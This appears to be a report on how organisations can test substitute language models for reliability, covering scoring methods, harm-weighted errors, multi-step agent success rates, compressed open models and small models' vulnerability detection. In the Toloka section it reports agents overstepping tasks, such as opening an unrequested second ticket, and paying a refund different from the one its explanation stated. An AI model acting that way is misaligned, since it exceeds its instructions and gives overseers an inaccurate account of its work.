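IFBench, from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), uses programs to check whether a response obeys its instructions. Its strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Its loose scoring makes standard changes to the response, such as removing formatting, and accepts it if any version passes. The *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the example of an email that has to end with a certain phrase. If the model bolds the phrase, the email can fail strict scoring and pass loose scoring.

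The choice of scoring decides whether Sol was worse than GPT-5.5 at following instructions:

| Model | Strict score | Loose score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 69.7% |

Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring. Of the 15,000 responses from each model, 771 of GPT-5.5's and 1,352 of Sol's failed only on format, while the number wrong under both methods was nearly the same.

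If a nurse reads the answers, the loose score is more accurate, because she can understand a referral code in bold. Booking software built to read the bare code may reject the bolded one. If a program reads the output, the strict score is therefore the relevant one, and the 3.9 points are a real loss of service.

A loss of this kind is often easier to repair than a loss of skill. The organisation can add a small program that removes the formatting before the booking software reads the answer, or show the model examples of correct output, which was enough to fix Qwen3-32B's XML at Verint. It should then rerun the strict test with the repair in place. The loose score only roughly indicates how much a repair could recover, because it also counts some responses that are really wrong as passes. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the two scores,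 gives the example of a response with the wrong number of words that passes once the checker removes its first line.

The harm from an answer the software can't read also depends on what the software does next. If it reports an error, it can query the model again or pass the case to a person, but if it skips the patient without an alert, a formatting fault can cause a missed emergency. A test of a substitute should therefore run through to the booking system and count the patients who get the right appointment.

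### Toloka's 711 business workflows

Toloka, a company that runs its own model rankings, compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*. The test covered 711 workflows in which the model acts on a company's records, across six areas including airlines, logistics and manufacturing. Each model attempted every workflow five times, and an attempt passed only if the database ended up exactly as experts had specified.

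At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 passed 65.7% of the time, Sol 62.0% and Terra 57.0%. On public tests of similar abilities, however, Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight, and Terra beat it on six of seven. A company that lost access to GPT-5.5 and chose the cheaper Terra based on those rankings would have had a pass rate nearly nine points lower on work like this. Toloka's results agree well with a public index across seventeen other models, but individual models typically fall about nine points above or below the overall trend. A company therefore couldn't detect a loss of this size from the index, but could by running both models on the same tasks.

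Sol did as well as GPT-5.5 on the most difficult fifth of the tasks and fell furthest behind on fairly easy ones. A company that tested only its hardest cases, expecting a weaker model to fail there first, could have missed the decline.

Across four comparisons, Toloka found 123 cases in which GPT-5.5 passed at least four of five attempts and a GPT-5.6 model passed at most one, and only 30 cases of the reverse. With only five attempts per model, a task that each model passes half the time would fall in the first group by chance about 3.5% of the time. It would be equally likely to fall in the second group, so chance probably explains no more than about 30 of the 123 cases.

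AI reviewers read all these cases. In about a third of the regressions, the model had done too much, for example by opening a second ticket after finishing the job. In about a quarter, it had written a wrong value. In one travel cancellation, GPT-5.6 correctly worked out a refund of $662 but then paid $697, an error that someone grading only its explanation would have missed.

Toloka collected the GPT-5.5 results in April and May and the GPT-5.6 results in July, and concedes that hidden changes on OpenAI's servers could account for some of the difference. Anyone who compares a substitute's answers with an incumbent's saved answers has a similar problem, since their own tools and data may have changed since those answers were saved. Running a third, unchanged model at both times would help detect such changes.

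### Right every time

Fifty answers to one question show how reliable a model is on that exact wording, but users word things differently, and a model can fail on a version nobody tested. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures reliability both across repeated answers to the same question and across close variants of it. Its 544 short questions are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

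Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in all. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

and the family's score is the product of this number over its four questions. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth five times out of six. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%, but the family's score is only 5/15, or 33%.

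The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. Further down the ranking, the two scores are much further apart:

| Model | Right on one try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

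This comparison is between strong models and weaker ones that might replace them, unlike the GPT upgrades. Claude Haiku 5.5 is 10 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on a single try and 32 points behind when it has to be right every time. A service that needs consistent answers could therefore lose far more by switching than the single-try score suggests.

The strict score also depends on how a model's errors are spread across questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get sixteen answers right in a row only about 70% of the time. It does better because it fails a few questions consistently and almost never fails the rest. Consistent failures are easier to plan for, since the organisation can find them by testing and send those cases to a person. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always failed and the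 rest to questions it failed only sometimes.

The benchmark exaggerates the problem for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Visual mistakes also account for 73% of the wrong answers. The benchmark's figures imply that Haiku 5.5 would score about 68% on the text questions alone, which is more relevant to a practice that sends it written summaries. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested whether they could do so sixteen times.

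Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the strict measure at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at its lowest. A service that has to run its substitute at a low setting to finish in time should test it at that setting.

### Writing variants of one's own cases

Kelly and colleagues made variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout, without changing the task or its difficulty. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did something similar for medicine in *First, do NOHARM*, starting with 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had asked specialists. For each case, an AI model suggested twenty changes, such as an extra past illness, and specialists picked ten that changed the description but not the right advice. All the AI systems they tested did worse on these variants.

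A medical practice could use the same method:

1. Choose about fifty old summaries, including most of the serious ones, and have a doctor confirm the right decision for each.
2. Ask an AI model for twenty small changes to each summary. It might reorder the symptoms, add a broken wrist from 2019, introduce spelling mistakes or rewrite the summary in the words of a worried relative.
3. Have a doctor pick three that leave the right decision unchanged.
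4. Add one variant in which a small detail does change the decision, such as chest pain that now spreads to the arm. Otherwise a model could look consistent by ignoring details.
5. Run every version several times on both models, and count the families in which each model is always right.

The third step takes the most care. Kelly and colleagues had to discard 115 of 251 families because the questions were ambiguous, the reference answers were wrong or a variant had changed the task. The practice should also choose the variants before it sees either model's answers. If it kept only those the substitute got wrong, the substitute would look worse than it is.

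Testing a model on a family of four versions of the same question reveals weaknesses that a single version can hide. Among the twelve best models in Kelly and colleagues' test, most families with any error had errors on only one of the four versions. In one family, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same version, although nearly all of them handled the other three well. A practice that had tested only one of those three would have missed the failure.

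### Weighting errors by harm

Cortico's seven-to-one penalty for missed urgent patients is a simple way of weighting errors by harm. With more types of error, the tester gives each one its own weight. If the service sees n_t cases of type t in every thousand, the model gets a share e_t of them wrong, and each error does harm w_t, the expected harm is

$$H = \sum_t n_t \, e_t \, w_t$$

In an invented example, two models each decide correctly for 950 of a practice's next 1,000 patients. A needless referral counts as 1, a delayed diagnosis as 10 and a missed emergency as 100.

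| Type of patient | Patients | Weight | Incumbent's errors | Substitute's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, referred needlessly | 900 | 1 | 45 | 37 |
| Urgent, diagnosed late | 80 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Emergency, missed | 20 | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Total errors | | | 50 | 50 |
| Expected harm | | | 185 | 617 |

Both models are 95% accurate, but the substitute does more than three times as much harm. It refers fewer people needlessly but misses four more emergencies.

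A similar pattern appeared in a Turkish intensive care unit. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* (Gulen, Gözden and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors with GPT-4o, now an old model, on blood tests from 50 patients. The doctors were right 82% of the time and the model 72%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the model did significantly worse on a harm score with weights set in advance, at 0.184 to the doctors' 0.064. It called four of 24 complex disorders normal, a mistake the doctors never made.

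Weighting errors by severity can also make models look more alike. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, many of which mentioned treatments or devices that don't exist. Depending on the model, 73% to 100% of answers contained something unsupported, often a reference that the researchers couldn't verify. Only 10% to 16% contained an error that could change a patient's treatment, and the study was too small to show whether the models differed on such errors. A clinic that rejected a substitute because of its unverifiable references might have rejected a model about as safe as the one it already used.

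The share of a model's errors that are harmful is a poor measure of total harm. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, 11 of 17 errors by OpenAI's o3 were harmful, compared with 37 of 114 by Mistral Large. A larger share of o3's errors were harmful, but it made far fewer harmful errors overall.

The weights need a source outside the test, which for the bank could be money. For medicine, Wu and colleagues had three doctors independently rate thousands of possible actions, and counted an error as severe only if all three agreed. Failures to act made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a grader who checks only what a model wrote would miss most of them.

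Even a careful panel has to decide how much worse a severe error is than a mild one. *HALF* (2025), a method for assessing fairness, gives severe, moderate and mild uses of a model weights of 3, 2 and 1, and moves a use to a higher level when the setting is riskier, as with translation in a hospital. If the errors in the example were weighted this way, the expected harm would be 56 for the incumbent and 68 for the substitute, which is only about a fifth higher. The substitute is worse under any weights that rank the three errors in this order, but whether it stays within a limit on harm depends on the weights chosen. The practice should fix its weights before the test, as it would a non-inferiority margin, and check whether other reasonable weights would change the decision.

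A harm score can also depend on very few cases. In the example, missed emergencies contribute 500 of the substitute's 617 points, but only 20 patients had emergencies. With so few, one model could easily miss one and the other five by chance. If the practice instead tests both models on 400 past emergencies, it has to apply the resulting error rates to the 20 emergencies it expects per thousand patients.

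## Small open models in tasks of many steps

A substitute that runs on an organisation's own machines would still be available in most cases where a frontier model becomes unavailable. It has to be an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine a model's answers. Some of the strongest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters and need a cluster of expensive processors, so many organisations could run only a small one.

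A small model may answer single questions well enough and still fail as an agent. An agent is software in which a model works through a task in steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. The medical practice's four-step referral, from reading the summary to writing the letter, would be a task for an agent, and an error at any step can spoil the referral.

### The case for small models

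In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues argue that small models are good enough for most of what agents do. They count a model as small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers fast enough for one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

The main argument for using small models in agents is that an agent uses only a narrow part of a large model's abilities. Developers give the model a tightly worded instruction, and the answer must fit a fixed format because other software reads it. *AgentFloor* (2026) starts from the similar observation that many of an agent's calls to its model are just a search, a lookup or a single submission. A team can train a small model further on one such job in a few hours of processor time. Running a model with seven billion parameters also costs 10 to 30 times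 less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

Belcak and colleagues rely on published benchmarks as evidence that small models are capable enough. One example is xLAM-2-8B, a Salesforce model with eight billion parameters that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. In *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models*, Garg, Gaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with at most 250 million parameters on six tasks and found them comparable to far larger ones on four. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, judged 95% of restaurant and shop reviews correctly, compared with 84% for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion. But the best small model solved 12.8% of the problems that required writing working code, compared with 65.9% for DeepSeek R1.

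A small model can score well on efficiency and still be too inaccurate for a critical task. *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined accuracy, speed, memory and delay into one ratio and compared 16 models. On school mathematics, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ranked first with 58% of its answers right, which would be too few for a service that needed 90%. Llama 3.1 70B got 92% right but ranked near the bottom.

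Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could reliably handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on what each agent uses its model for, and didn't run the agents with small models.

They also have in mind a mixed system, in which small models do the routine work and a large one is available when needed. An organisation that has lost its frontier model may have to use the small model for everything. If a task takes 20 calls, and the small model handles 12 perfectly and gets each of the other eight right 90% of the time, it would finish only 43% of such tasks.

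To the objection that larger models of the same generation understand language better, Belcak and colleagues reply that further training closes the gap on a narrow task, and that agents break complex problems into simple ones anyway. They concede that a provider who keeps one large model constantly in use by serving many customers might still be cheaper, and they call that question open. NVIDIA, the chip maker behind the paper, invites criticism and publishes letters on its website.

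Other researchers who build small agents report the agents' weaknesses. *AgenticQwen* (2026) trained small models to use tools and found that they still struggled with open-ended work and very long inputs. *EffGen* (2026) cites an older benchmark in which open models lagged behind commercial ones mainly in following instructions and planning several steps ahead. Siraj and Barbati (2026) reply most directly to the case for small models in *When Is Smaller Greener?*. They accept that small models suit short tasks, but object that the case compares models call by call and ignores task length.

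### From one step to a whole task

Per-step reliability is the probability p that a model gets one step of a longer task right. If a task has L steps, all of them must succeed, and an error at one step has no bearing on the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$S = p^L$$

A model that gets 95% of steps right looks nearly as good as one that gets 99% right, until the task gets longer:

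| Steps | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 81% | 96% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% |

The gap between the two models' success rates grows from four percentage points at one step to 54 at forty, then shrinks because both models usually fail on longer tasks. So a longer task can take a model over a capability cliff even if no single step is harder. A practice that tested the weaker model on the four-step referral would see a tolerable loss, but the model could become useless if the practice then extended its job to booking the scan, informing the patient and updating the record.

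If the service needs a success rate R, the longest task that a model can take on has

$$L_{\max} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln p}$$

steps. For R = 90%, that is ten steps at 99% reliability and two at 95%. Small gains near the top are worth a great deal, since a model with 99.9% could manage 105 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue that short benchmarks understate progress in AI. It applies equally to a loss, because a substitute that trails by one point on a short benchmark may manage only a tenth of the length.

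The formula also gives the per-step reliability a task requires, R^(1/L). To complete 90% of 20-step tasks, a model must get 99.5% of steps right. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need 569 steps in a row, or 29 complete tasks, without an error, so a few hundred single questions are not enough.

### The crossover length

Failed attempts also use up energy, money and time. Siraj and Barbati therefore compare models by what they use for each completed task. If a step uses c units of a resource, an attempt at the whole task uses cL. A model that succeeds with probability p^L needs 1/p^L attempts on average, so each completed task uses

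$$U = \frac{cL}{p^L}$$

Take a weaker model with 95% reliability that uses a tenth as much energy per step as a stronger one with 99%. On a 20-step task, it needs 2.8 attempts for each success and the stronger model 1.2, so its advantage shrinks from ten times to about four. Setting U equal for both models and taking logarithms gives the crossover length, at which the advantage disappears:

$$L^* = \frac{\ln(c_2/c_1)}{\ln(p_2/p_1)} = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(0.99/0.95)} \approx 56 \text{ steps}$$

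On longer tasks, the model that looked cheap uses more energy than the expensive one.

Each resource has its own crossover length. If the weaker model takes half as long per step, it loses its time advantage after 17 steps. Between 17 and 56 steps, it saves energy but takes longer, so the organisation has to decide whether time or energy matters more. The hypothetical bank, whose alerts have to be ready by 6 a.m., would probably choose the stronger model in that range.

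This version of the formula assumes that every failed attempt runs to the end. If the software notices a failed step and stops at once, failed attempts use less energy, and the energy crossover in the example moves from 56 steps to about 81.

### A pilot with 15 open models

Siraj and Barbati tested these predictions on 15 open models from five developers, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and measured the graphics card's energy use. They wrote two artificial tasks with 150 steps each. In the order task, the model keeps a running total as a customer adds and removes items. In the tools task, it handles a customer's five orders and has to answer each request with exactly the right command. About half of the requests refer back to earlier ones, such as a request to send one order to the same city as another.

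Each model ran each task 15 times. The table shows the estimated reliability per step for five of the models, and the approximate number of steps each could take with a 90% chance of making no error.

| Model | Order task, per step | Steps at 90% | Tools task, per step | Steps at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.78% | 9 | 92.96% | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.80% | 52 | 94.76% | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.91% | 112 | 97.10% | 4 |
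| Ministral 3 14B | 99.85% | 72 | 97.79% | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.95% | 230 | 98.78% | 9 |

On the order task, all five models look almost perfect at each step, yet the longest task they can handle differs by a factor of 25. The kind of work matters just as much, since Qwen3.8 27B was no more reliable with the tools than Llama 3.2 3B was with the running total. An organisation therefore has to measure reliability on its own kind of task.

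The model that used the least energy per completed task changed with the number of steps, as the formula predicts. In the order task, it was Llama 3.2 3B from 3 steps to about 100, and Qwen3 8B beyond that. At 20 steps, the Llama model used about a tenth of the energy of Qwen3.8 27B. At 100 steps, however, the even smaller Qwen3 1.7B used almost four times as much as Qwen3 8B. In the tools task, larger models had the advantage at far fewer steps, and from about 50 to 60 steps onward the largest model also used the least energy.

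Siraj and Barbati observed 88 crossovers in energy between pairs of models. For 72 of them, the length predicted by the formula was inside the 95% interval around the observed length. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because they calculated the predictions from the same runs in which they observed the crossovers, and the intervals are wide with 15 runs per model. For Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3.8 27B in the tools task, the formula predicted a crossover at 55 steps, and they observed it at 49, with an interval from 23 to 88.

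The reliability figures are also less precise than they look. The 95% interval for Qwen3.8 27B in the tools task runs from 98.0% to 99.3%. Over 20 steps, the model would complete 66% of the tasks at the low end of that interval and 87% at the high end.

### Work that nobody can repeat

The model that costs least per completed task can still complete too few tasks. Siraj and Barbati show this with hypothetical models on a 40-step customer-service task that includes a payment. The agent may try each task at most twice, and the service must complete 95% of tasks.

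| Model | Per step | Energy per completed task | Done in one attempt | Done within two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 97% | 8.1 Wh | 30% | 50% |
| B | 99% | 13.2 Wh | 67% | 89% |
| A | 99.5% | 19.6 Wh | 82% | 97% |

Model C uses the least energy but leaves half the customers without an answer. Only model A performs the task acceptably, but it uses more than twice as much energy. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't change the energy per completed task, because energy use and the number of completed tasks fall in the same proportion. Energy per completed task therefore can't show whether a model meets the minimum acceptable level of service.

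Retrying also depends on noticing the failure before it does harm. A program can check whether an extracted table adds up and run the job again if it doesn't. If the bank's agent releases a fraudulent payment, the money is gone, and the bank may not learn of it for days.

In the tools task of the pilot, no model had a 90% chance of getting beyond about nine steps on its first attempt. Siraj and Barbati conclude that the organisation should then change the task instead of looking for another model. It can ask a person to confirm each irreversible step, or split the task into parts that software can check separately. For example, a model that is 95% reliable at each step completes 74% of 20-step tasks if it gets three attempts at each task. If the organisation splits each task into four parts of five steps and allows three attempts at each part, the same model completes 95%, as long as the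 checks catch every error.

### When steps are not alike

The formula p^L assumes that every step is equally hard and unaffected by earlier steps. Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption with a task that required no planning. They gave the model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. At each step, the model only had to look up a number and add it.

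Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of this group, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without an error. If it had kept getting 99% of steps right, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 steps, so its accuracy must have fallen during the run.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at step 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at step 100 than at the start. This drop almost disappeared in models with over 200 billion parameters, but their own earlier errors still made them less accurate.

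An error that leads to further errors doesn't change p^L, since the task has already failed at the first one. The further errors matter when a task can still succeed after a mistake. One wrong total in an order is easy to correct, but if the model also gets the next ten wrong, somebody has to redo the order. For the formula, the decline in accuracy with a clean history is the more serious problem, because it makes an estimate from short tasks too optimistic for long ones.

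Asking the models to check their own answers helped little. Some reached their text limit, and others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only the latest part of the conversation worked better, but this suits only tasks in which the earlier part no longer matters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current models can reason this way, but a service might turn the feature off to save time, as Verint did with Qwen3-32B. Turning it off is riskier for long tasks than for single answers, where it is a sensible choice.

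In their pilot, Siraj and Barbati also found departures in the other direction, with several mid-sized models making their errors later in the order task than a constant rate implies. At some lengths, these models' actual success rate differed from p^L by 30 to 45 percentage points. An organisation that can run whole tasks should use the measured success rate at each length and keep the formula for rough planning.

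Agents can also recover from mistakes. If a model gets a step right with probability p and repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage, its effective reliability is

$$p' = p + r(1-p)$$

A model that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five of its errors does as well as one that gets 99% right and repairs none. A test that stops at the first error would not measure these repairs.

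An average success rate per step can be misleading when some steps are harder than others. Suppose a model always gets 18 steps of a 20-step task right and gets each of the other two right half the time. It averages 95% per step but completes 25% of the tasks, not the 36% expected if it had a 95% chance on every step. In that case, a person could take over the two hard steps and leave the rest to the model.

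Tasks also differ in difficulty. If half of them are trivial and the model is 90% reliable on each step of the other half, its average per-step reliability is again 95%, but it completes 56% of the 20-step tasks. Retrying would help less than the formula suggests, because the failures come from the hard half.

Both experiments used synthetic tasks with one correct answer at each step. Sinha and colleagues warn that doing well in their experiment is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent may have dozens of possible actions and more than one good route. They also read annotated records of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks, and estimate that in 20% to 48% of the failures, earlier errors appeared to lead to later ones. They acknowledge that deciding which steps count as correct in such tasks is a matter of judgement.

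### Fifteen tasks from a real data project

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, set tasks closer to ordinary office work. They drew the 15 tasks from an urban transport project they had taken part in. A model might have to clean a timetable, count the departures at each stop, match museums to the nearest stop or write a report with charts. Programs checked the finished files.

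The study covers 16 set-ups of open models, all on a single consumer graphics card. Each set-up tried every task five times under each of three conditions, for 3,600 attempts in total. In the first condition, the model had to deliver everything in a single answer. In the second, it also got a summary of the input files. In the third, it could open files, run its own programs, look at the results and correct them before submitting. The table omits the second condition and shows the Qwen models in compressed form.

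| Model | Single answer | With tools | Tasks solved all five times | Median time with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 4.0% | 10.7% | 0 of 15 | 40 s |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 12.0% | 77.3% | 10 of 15 | 30 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 28.0% | 80.0% | 9 of 15 | 43 s |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 62.7% | 98.7% | 14 of 15 | 79 s |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 42.7% | 93.3% | 12 of 15 | 23 s |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 72.0% | 96.0% | 14 of 15 | 86 s |
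| Qwen 3.6 35B | 62.7% | 97.3% | 14 of 15 | 26 s |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 65.3% | 93.3% | 12 of 15 | 45 s |

Capability increases sharply between two and four billion parameters. The 2B model couldn't reliably operate the tools. It produced every malformed command and every endless loop in this group, so the chance to correct itself helped little. The 4B model could operate the tools, and its success rate rose by 65 points.

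These results are good evidence that recovering from errors matters. Without tools, nearly half of all failures were programs that crashed. With tools, only 2 of 115 failures were crashes, because the models saw the error messages and fixed the programs. The 4B model was 51 points behind the 27B model on single answers but 21 points behind with tools, so an organisation that tested only single answers would probably have rejected the smaller model.

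A model can recover from an error only when it can see that something is wrong. One task was to write a query for Wikidata, an online database, but the models had no network connection and couldn't run it. Even with tools, 26 of 40 attempts failed. Seventeen of the failed queries left out information the prompt required, which running the query once would have revealed.

The extra chances require more text and time. A typical attempt with tools made 12 model calls, used about 50 times as much text as a single answer, and took three times as long. If the substitute has to clear a queue before the office closes, the test should measure how long it takes.

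Size alone is a poor guide to choosing a model. Llama 3.1 8B, the oldest model in the study, passed 8.0% of its attempts without tools and 1.3% with them, far below the newer 4B model. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, passed 34.7% with tools, while the smaller Gemma 4 12B passed 81.3%. The Qwen models called 35B use only about three billion of their parameters at a time, so they finished in a third of the time the 27B models took, with similar results.

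Newer generations were not clearly better either. From Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, the success rate fell slightly for the 27B model and rose slightly for the 35B one, and chance could explain both changes. Qwen 3.8 27B scored no higher than its predecessors but needed about half as many tool calls. García-Carrasco and colleagues limited how long it could reason, so it might have done better at its usual setting.

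The averages also don't show how consistent the models are. The 9B model passed slightly more attempts overall than the 4B model but passed all five attempts on one fewer task. With only 15 tasks, neither difference means much. The 95% interval for the 9B model's success rate runs from 63% to 93%.

To check the tasks, García-Carrasco and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much larger hosted model, once on each. With tools, it passed all 15. This result can't show how much a service would lose by replacing it with the 27B model, which came within a point or two of a perfect score. A model with a true success rate of 82% would pass all 15 tasks about one time in twenty.

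Every attempt started from the same fixed input files, so a mistake in one task never carried over to the next. In the original project, mistakes could carry over because the output of one task fed another. If three tasks of average difficulty had to succeed in a row, and their outcomes were independent, the 9B model would complete 51% of the chains and the 27B model 96%, a gap of 45 points compared with 19 on single tasks.

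### Compressed models

The 27B models fit on that graphics card only because someone had compressed them. Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number, so 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes, but the card has 24. The common remedy is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If the weights in a small group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, for example, the permitted values could be a tenth apart, and a weight of 0.43 would become 0.4. At four bits per weight, the model needs about 14 gigabytes, plus some overhead.

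Rounding slightly changes how strongly a model favors one word over another. This makes no difference when the preference is strong, but when two words are nearly tied, it may change which one the model picks and turn a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. These changes can cancel out in the average. An early paper on this, *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024), found that compressed models can keep their average accuracy while many individual answers change. Answers that get reliably worse are called item-level regressions.

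García-Carrasco and colleagues could run the three smallest Qwen 3.5 models both ways, so they compared the two forms on the 15 tasks with tools:

| Size | 16 bits | 4 bits | Effect of compression (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 9.3% | 10.7% | +1.3 points (−8.0 to +10.7) |
| 4B | 69.3% | 77.3% | +8.0 points (−1.3 to +17.3) |
| 9B | 81.3% | 80.0% | −1.3 points (−10.7 to +8.0) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but this does not show that compression is harmless. Only the 4B model passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of five points. For the 9B model, the data are consistent with a loss of up to 10.7 points. The 4B model's apparent gain from compression is probably luck, since the uncompressed version scored eight points higher on single answers.

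Compression still looks worthwhile for an organisation with limited hardware. The compressed 9B model takes up about 6.5 gigabytes and passed 80.0% of its attempts, while the uncompressed 4B model takes up about 8 gigabytes and passed 69.3%. Stronger compression is riskier. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a study by Giagnorio and others of code-writing models, in which compression to four bits saved about 70% of the memory without a significant loss in performance. Models compressed to two or three bits benefited from extra tuning on examples of code.

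An organisation that plans to run a compressed agent should test it on tasks as long as its real ones. Suppose compression lowers per-step reliability from 99.5% to 99%. Detecting this drop by testing single steps would take about 4,700 steps per version of the model. Over a task of 100 steps, the same drop lowers the success rate from 61% to 37%, which could be detected with about 65 complete tasks per version. The models would run somewhat more steps in total, but people or programs would have to grade only 65 results per version.

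## Small models and the software flaws found by Mythos

Searching a large program for security flaws also takes many steps, because a model has to choose where to look, recognise a mistake and check that it is one. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that only selected partners could use it. The company wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Within two days, the security firm AISLE published tests in which small, cheap models recognised some of the same flaws. A security team that lost Mythos 5 in the June withdrawal might have concluded from these tests that a small model could replace it.

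*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its own search. Mythos first rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest rated, with little instruction beyond finding a vulnerability. Each copy could run the program to check suspected flaws, and a final copy reviewed the reports. Searching the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

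The flaw in OpenBSD was 27 years old and subtle, because it appears only when several harmless-looking conditions coincide. Mythos also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. That flaw is a textbook mistake where the program doesn't check that incoming data fits the space reserved for it.

### One function at a time

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, reports the firm's tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE isolated each flawed function (a short section of a program that does one job) from the surrounding code. It added some explanation of what the function was for and asked eight models, in a single message, whether the code had security flaws.

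All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw in the OpenBSD function and proposed the right repair. Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly, declared the OpenBSD code safe.

A third test used a short Java program that seems to pass a user's input into a database query but discards it, so the right answer is that nobody can currently attack it. The table shows six of the models, with AISLE's own grades for the OpenBSD explanations.

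| Model | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw | Harmless Java program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Found | A+ | Wrong |
| Kimi K2 | Found | A− | Right |
| Gemma 4 31B | Found | B+ | Wrong |
| DeepSeek R1 | Found | B− | Right |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Found | C | Right |
| Qwen3 32B | Found | F | Right in 3 of 4 runs |

The best model on the OpenBSD flaw failed the Java test, as did many larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fort concludes that no model is consistently best at security work. Each column covers a single piece of code, and many of the models answered only once, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance. Still, the changes are reason enough for a security team to test a substitute separately on each kind of flaw it cares about.

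### The same function after the repair

After AISLE published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran both versions through six models, three times each.

| Model | Flagged the flawed version | Flagged the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
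| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

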